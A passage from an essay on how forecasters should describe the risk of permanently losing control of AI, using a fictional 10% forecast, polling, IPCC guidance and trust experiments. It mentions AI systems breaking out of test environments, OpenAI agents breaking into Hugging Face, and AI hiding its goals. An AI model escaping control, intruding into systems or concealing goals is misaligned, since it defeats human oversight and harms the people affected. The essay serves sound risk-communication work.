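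Most Americans don't seem to think AI leaders are issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt; 26% thought so in the Politico poll. People can believe the warnings without trusting the companies, though, and 74% of Quinnipiac respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same survey, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That result counts against the idea that extinction talk weakens the case for regulation, although support for regulation was already high before September.

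### Could alarm produce bad rules?

Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the US lose its technological lead. When the Reuters poll asked people about this trade-off, 73% thought it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. This is useful evidence about public opinion because respondents were given the opposing argument, but it doesn't establish who is right about the consequences of regulation.

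A more general worry is that alarmed people will support almost anything that sounds protective. "Independent safety standards" could mean that outside experts can block a dangerous model, or that a company fills in a form. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, pointed out that voters who told its pollsters they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems had not said whether it should be $15,000 or $50,000 a year. Public pressure can persuade a legislature to act on AI, but it gives officials little guidance on what to do. About half of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed felt too poorly informed to decide.

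## How to describe a stark and uncertain outcome

Suppose five forecasters each estimate the chance that people permanently lose control of AI systems by 2040. Their median is 10%, and they treat their lowest and highest estimates, 2% and 25%, as the plausible range. The forecast is fictional, but it resembles published ones. The group could describe it in an alarming way:

> Humanity is running out of time. One morning, power stations, banks and armies could stop responding because the AI systems that run them have locked everyone out. Experts say there is a serious possibility that we will lose control of AI. Some put the chance as high as 25%, and nobody knows how to stop it.

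Or it could describe the same forecast in a soothing way:

> Fears of losing control of AI are overblown. Forecasters see a 90% chance that people will stay in charge, and some put the risk as low as 2%. Today's AI systems could not escape human control, and researchers are already working on safeguards.

Readers might think the group expects a catastrophe if they read only the first draft, or that it sees no real danger if they read only the second.

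### Repairing the drafts

The alarming draft's main claim is "there is a serious possibility that we will lose control of AI". This leaves the outcome undefined, since losing control could mean anything from an AI agent deleting the wrong files to AI systems ruling the world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. That definition includes losses people could eventually reverse, while the forecasters mean only permanent ones. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer events. If the forecasters also exclude that, they could write "AI systems escape everyone's control and people never regain it".

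The claim has no time limit either. Adding "by 2040" helps, but some readers will take that to mean the start of the year and others the end. Nobody could know in 2040 that a loss of control was permanent, so the date has to refer to when people lose control. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the 14 years from 2027 to 2040 would mean about 0.75% a year and 43% by the end of 2100. Without a date, a reader could therefore greatly underestimate the danger by assuming the 10% covers the whole century, or greatly overestimate it by assuming it covers only next year.

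The phrase "serious possibility" doesn't give a probability, and Kent's colleagues each meant something different by it. "Unlikely", in the soothing draft, is hardly clearer. Both drafts should state the probability as "a 10% chance".

The soothing draft is also one-sided, because it mentions only the 90%, and it misdescribes the 90%. That figure is the chance that people do not permanently lose control by the end of 2040, which includes futures in which they lose control for a year and regain it, or lose it for good in 2041. If the forecasters see a 5% chance of a temporary loss before the end of 2040, the chance that people stay in charge throughout is only 85%. Giving both frames can mislead readers unless the writer works out which outcomes the second one covers.

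"As high as 25%" and "as low as 2%" each give one forecaster's estimate without its basis. Readers can't work out the median from this range or its midpoint, 13.5%. They also need to know that the estimates are personal judgements and what the main evidence is on each side. One sentence of evidence for each side is enough to answer the two questions about evidence that Lohn recommends asking.

The story of the morning when the power stations stop responding is told without a probability. As with Linda the bank teller, the detail can make the story seem more likely than it is. If the forecasters gave this sequence of events a 1% chance, they could keep the story, state the 1% and explain that it is one of many sequences that make up the 10%. In a short text, it is simpler to cut the story.

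"Nobody knows how to stop it" presents a threat without any possible response, which may make readers less willing to think about it. "Researchers are already working on safeguards" has the opposite fault because it implies that the work will succeed. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting what AI systems can access and are allowed to do, and acknowledge that keeping AI out of critical settings could reduce its benefits. The forecasters can describe these limits, admit they don't know how much this would help, and explain what they assumed about safeguards when they estimated 10%.

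With these changes, the text becomes:

> We estimate a 10% chance that AI systems escape everyone's control before the end of 2040 and people never regain it, and a 90% chance that this does not happen. The 90% includes the chance that people lose control for a time and then recover it. The 10% is the middle of our five forecasters' personal judgements, which ran from 2% to 25%, rather than a measured rate, because nothing like this has happened before. AI systems have already broken out of test environments, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. But a permanent loss of control would require AI systems to keep outmanoeuvring everyone who tried to stop them, and we know of none that has done so. We would lower our estimate if researchers could reliably detect when an AI system is hiding its goals, and raise it if companies let AI systems run power grids or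 banks without close supervision. Restricting what AI systems can access might reduce the risk by an unknown amount, but we would lose some of AI's benefits. Our estimate assumes that safeguards keep improving at about their present rate.

### Rules for informing people

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for experts who want to inform people. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarises them as follows: inform, not persuade; offer balance, not false balance; disclose uncertainties; state evidence quality; and inoculate against misinformation, which means correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

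The revised draft follows these rules fairly well. It describes a possible measure without campaigning for it, and its sentence about the 90% helps keep readers from assuming that people stay in charge in every other case. Giving the forecaster who said 2% as much space as the other four combined would be false balance. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". A text can meet that definition and still frighten people if the evidence is frightening.

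Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 1,959 UK adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two texts. One, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The other followed the rules, giving trial results and the frequency of side effects and stating that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Readers trusted the two texts about equally, at 5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale.

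The second experiment, with 1,034 people, was about building a nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the balanced text did better among people who started out neutral or sceptical. Among the 14% with the most favourable views of vaccines, the persuasive text did slightly better.

If this carries over to AI, people who doubt that AI is dangerous would trust the revised draft more than the alarming one. But both persuasive texts in the experiments promoted a technology, so they were closer to the soothing draft, and no alarming text was tested. Kerr and colleagues measured trust, anger and how much people mentally argued back, but not whether they understood the facts correctly.

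A balanced text may also win less support than a persuasive one. Readers of the persuasive text about nuclear power supported the new plant more, although they trusted the text less. The study had no group that read neither text, so the persuasive text may have raised support, or the balanced one may have lowered it.

Readers don't reliably recognise an honest text. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people read several vaccine messages and picked the one they found most trustworthy. While 28.3% chose a message that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, 29.0% chose one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk. The fewest people, 19.1%, chose a message that mixed the two formats in a way that made the benefit look large and the harms small.

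### The climate panel's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, distinguish likelihood from confidence, since the word "uncertain" can refer to either. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence, which ranges from "very low" to "very high", depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. "Low confidence" in the 10% forecast would mean that the evidence is weak, not that the chance is below 10%. The guidance warns authors not to treat confidence as a probability, a mistake the public could also easily make.

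On the likelihood scale, 10% counts as both "unlikely" (0–33%) and "very unlikely" (0–10%). Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range to either term when there is enough information to give one. But an author who followed their rules strictly would probably leave out the 10%, because they want authors to give an event's probability only when confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, as with loss of control, authors should describe the evidence and the agreement instead.

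This rule prevents a precise number from making a guess look like a measurement. But it would leave readers to guess the probability, as Kent's readers had to, so the revised draft keeps the 10% and states the estimate's weaknesses beside it.

Other parts of the guidance fit AI well. It encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes, because these can matter a great deal if severe or irreversible. It also suggests that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If the five forecasters had talked first, their range might have been 8% to 12%, which would look more certain but be no more accurate.

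### How international reports describe the risk

Bengio and colleagues avoid most of the errors in the alarming and soothing drafts. They define loss of control, describe possible safeguards and their limits, and list gaps in the evidence. They also explain why experts disagree, which is more useful than reporting only that they do. Experts have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

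But their section on loss of control gives no probability or date. It describes a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it would be so severe. A reader can't tell whether the second group means 1% or 50%.

More than 100 experts contributed, and they would probably never have agreed on one probability. But they could have included some published estimates with their definitions, such as the 5% and 10% medians from Grace's survey, to show readers the size of the disagreement.

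The United Nations panel is vaguer, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" gives no probability, and the panel's examples of malicious use, from fraud to biotechnology, differ so much in scale that it isn't clear what "catastrophic" covers.

Statements about current AI also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident doesn't show that the statement is now false, but anyone who repeats it should give its date. The soothing draft's claim that "Today's AI systems could not do it" also needs a date.

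### Which advice has evidence behind it

| Advice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Give a number with or instead of a probability word | Experiments with climate sentences, in which numbers improved readers' interpretations but many people still misread them |
| Add a numerical range | Experiments with statistics and short-term forecasts, in which trust fell slightly or not at all |
| Give both frames | Experiments with choices between options, in which fuller descriptions reduced the framing effect |
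| Follow all five of Blastland's rules | Two experiments on trust, with texts about vaccines and nuclear power |
| Mention a possible response | Research on fear appeals, which measured persuasion rather than accuracy |
| Define the outcome and the time limit | Judgement, though rewording survey questions does change experts' answers |
| Explain what the number is based on | Mostly judgement, since statements about the quality of evidence have had mixed effects on trust |
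| Give a story its own probability | Judgement |

None of this evidence comes from forecasts of AI catastrophe. The advice that rests on judgement isn't necessarily weaker than the advice that rests on evidence. For example, we don't need an experiment to show that people can't know which years a forecast covers unless someone tells them.

### Testing two drafts on readers

Forecasters can run a small experiment to check whether their text misleads readers. First they write down their answers to three questions: what probability they give the outcome, what would change that probability, and what the text recommends. Then they randomly assign readers to one of two drafts and ask them how they think the forecasters answered the same questions. They ask for readers' own views and level of worry only after that, so that they don't mistake disagreement with the forecast for misunderstanding.

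Suppose the group compares the revised draft with one that says only that there is "a small but serious chance" of permanently losing control by the end of 2040. Ten people read each draft and say what probability they think the authors have in mind:

| | "A small but serious chance" | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 | 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 20, 30 |
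| Mean answer | 10% | 12% |
| Readers who answered below 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Readers who answered 5% to 20% | 3 | 9 |
| Readers who answered above 20% | 2 | 1 |
| Average distance from 10% | 9 points | 4.4 points |

The first draft misled half its readers towards complacency and two towards alarm, but their errors cancelled out, so the mean of their answers was exactly right. The revised draft had a slightly worse mean, but nearly everyone who read it came reasonably close. The group should therefore count errors in each direction separately. It should also choose its limits before seeing any answers, because the ones used here, half and double the authors' estimate, are arbitrary.

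Readers can also misjudge in either direction what the text recommends. The forecasters say it recommends nothing and only describes one measure and its cost. If three readers find a call to ban AI in it and two find advice not to worry, all five have misread it.

Some readers will copy "10%" from the page without understanding it. One way to catch this is to ask them what chance the text gives that people stay in control throughout. The text doesn't include that figure, so anyone who answers 90% has made the same mistake as the soothing draft.

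Ten readers per draft is enough to spot a badly confusing sentence but not to compare two decent drafts. A test would need about 150 readers per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who answer within the limits.

The closest precedent is probably the nuclear power experiment, in which Kerr and colleagues piloted their texts and later asked readers to rate, on sliding scales, whether the text they had read was balanced and open about uncertainty. Readers noticed the difference between the versions. But people can rate a text as balanced and still get its main number wrong, so such ratings can't replace the three questions.

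In that experiment, Kerr and colleagues recorded people's opinions before showing them any text. This is worth copying because it revealed that sceptics responded differently. They asked a question to catch inattentive people after the text, and they acknowledge that removing people at that stage could bias the comparison. It would be safer to ask that question before the text.

### When readers stop after one sentence

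The revised draft is about 200 words long, more than three times the length of either earlier draft, and many people won't finish it. Kerr and colleagues' balanced vaccine text was also longer than the persuasive one, and readers found it took slightly more effort to read. They reported understanding it just as well, but they were paid about £1.60 to take part, whereas someone reading the news on a phone can stop at any point.

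The forecasters can prepare for this by making the first sentence understandable on its own. The current one already gives the outcome, the date and the number, which readers would find hardest to guess, but it doesn't make clear that the 10% is a personal judgement or that the forecasters disagreed. "Our five forecasters' estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, with a median of 10%" would make both clear, but readers would see three numbers before they knew what the numbers referred to.

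A shorter option is to call the 10% a "best guess". That might not be enough, because van der Bles and colleagues found that readers didn't take "estimated" or "around" as signs of uncertainty. "Guess" is blunter, and the group could test it in one of its drafts.

### When headlines drop the caveats

Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". The headline of Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient", which leaves out the improvement. Journalists sometimes keep such qualifications, as in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), which uses "deeply uncertain" in its first sentence.

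Forecasters can influence headlines they don't write through the wording of their press releases. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested how much this helps in a randomised trial of 312 press releases about health research. For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a study that had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested an explicit caveat that the study couldn't establish cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a fourth received neither. Press offices could reject any suggestion.

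News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested careful claims and 52% when they hadn't. The difference was small partly because many of the other press releases were already careful. Comparing press releases by their final wording gives a much larger gap, 60% against 32%, but this comparison isn't randomised, and careful press offices may differ in other ways.

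Only 20% of news stories based on press releases with a separate caveat included one. Still, careful wording didn't seem to reduce publicity, as 55% of press releases received coverage whether or not Adams and colleagues had suggested more careful claims. An earlier study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, also found no sign that caveats discouraged journalists. Among press releases that made causal claims about correlational research, 63% of those with a caveat received coverage, compared with 47% of those without.

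Forecasters should probably put the most important qualifications inside the claim itself. For example, they could suggest the headline "Forecasters see 10% chance of permanently losing control of AI by 2040". An editor would have to rewrite it to remove the number or the date, whereas a caveat in the fourth paragraph is easy to cut. An editor may still prefer "AI could escape human control, experts warn", and the temptation to use such a headline is likely to be greater for a forecast of AI catastrophe than for a study of wine and cancer.

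### When both frames don't cancel out

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider reporting the chances "both of dying and of surviving". They cite in support Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, which is evidence that framing matters but not that giving both frames solves the problem. DeKay's results suggest that giving both reduces the framing effect without removing it.

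One frame also has to come first. The revised draft opens with the 10% chance of losing control, which might alarm people more than opening with the 90% chance of keeping it. Neither order is neutral, but with the 10% first, readers at least know immediately which event the forecast is about.

The group could test both orders. If readers of both versions think the forecast is 10% but one set is more worried, the order has affected how people feel without misleading them about the forecast. If one order makes people think the forecast is 20%, the group should use the other. The test can't show how worried people *ought* to be about a 10% chance, so it can't identify an order that is neutral in every sense.

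### When calm wording hides the danger

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) argues that the IPCC's careful vocabulary supports overly cautious assessments. AI forecasters could have the same problem. A paragraph about losing control of the world can sound routine if it repeats words like "estimate", "might" and "unknown amount" too often.

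The forecasters are unsure whether people will lose control of AI, but they are sure that losing it permanently would be terrible, so they don't need to hedge the second claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The revised draft never explains what a permanent loss of control would mean for people. It needs one more sentence after the first: "If this happened, people could no longer decide their own future, and many or all of them might die."

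That sentence will frighten some readers, but it doesn't mislead them, because it specifies what the 10% is a chance of. The "might" is necessary because people could survive without any power. The sentence shouldn't go in the suggested headline, where readers could easily misread "10% chance" and "all might die" as a 10% chance of extinction, which nobody in the group has estimated.

Even with this addition, the text may win less support for regulation than a persuasive one would, if the result for nuclear power also holds for AI. Forecasters who believe that governments should act could finish the forecast and then write "We think governments should restrict AI systems' access to critical infrastructure", with their reasons. Readers who disagreed with the recommendation could still use the forecast. Kerr and colleagues suggest that a text could include both the information they recommend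 and an open recommendation, though they didn't test such a text.
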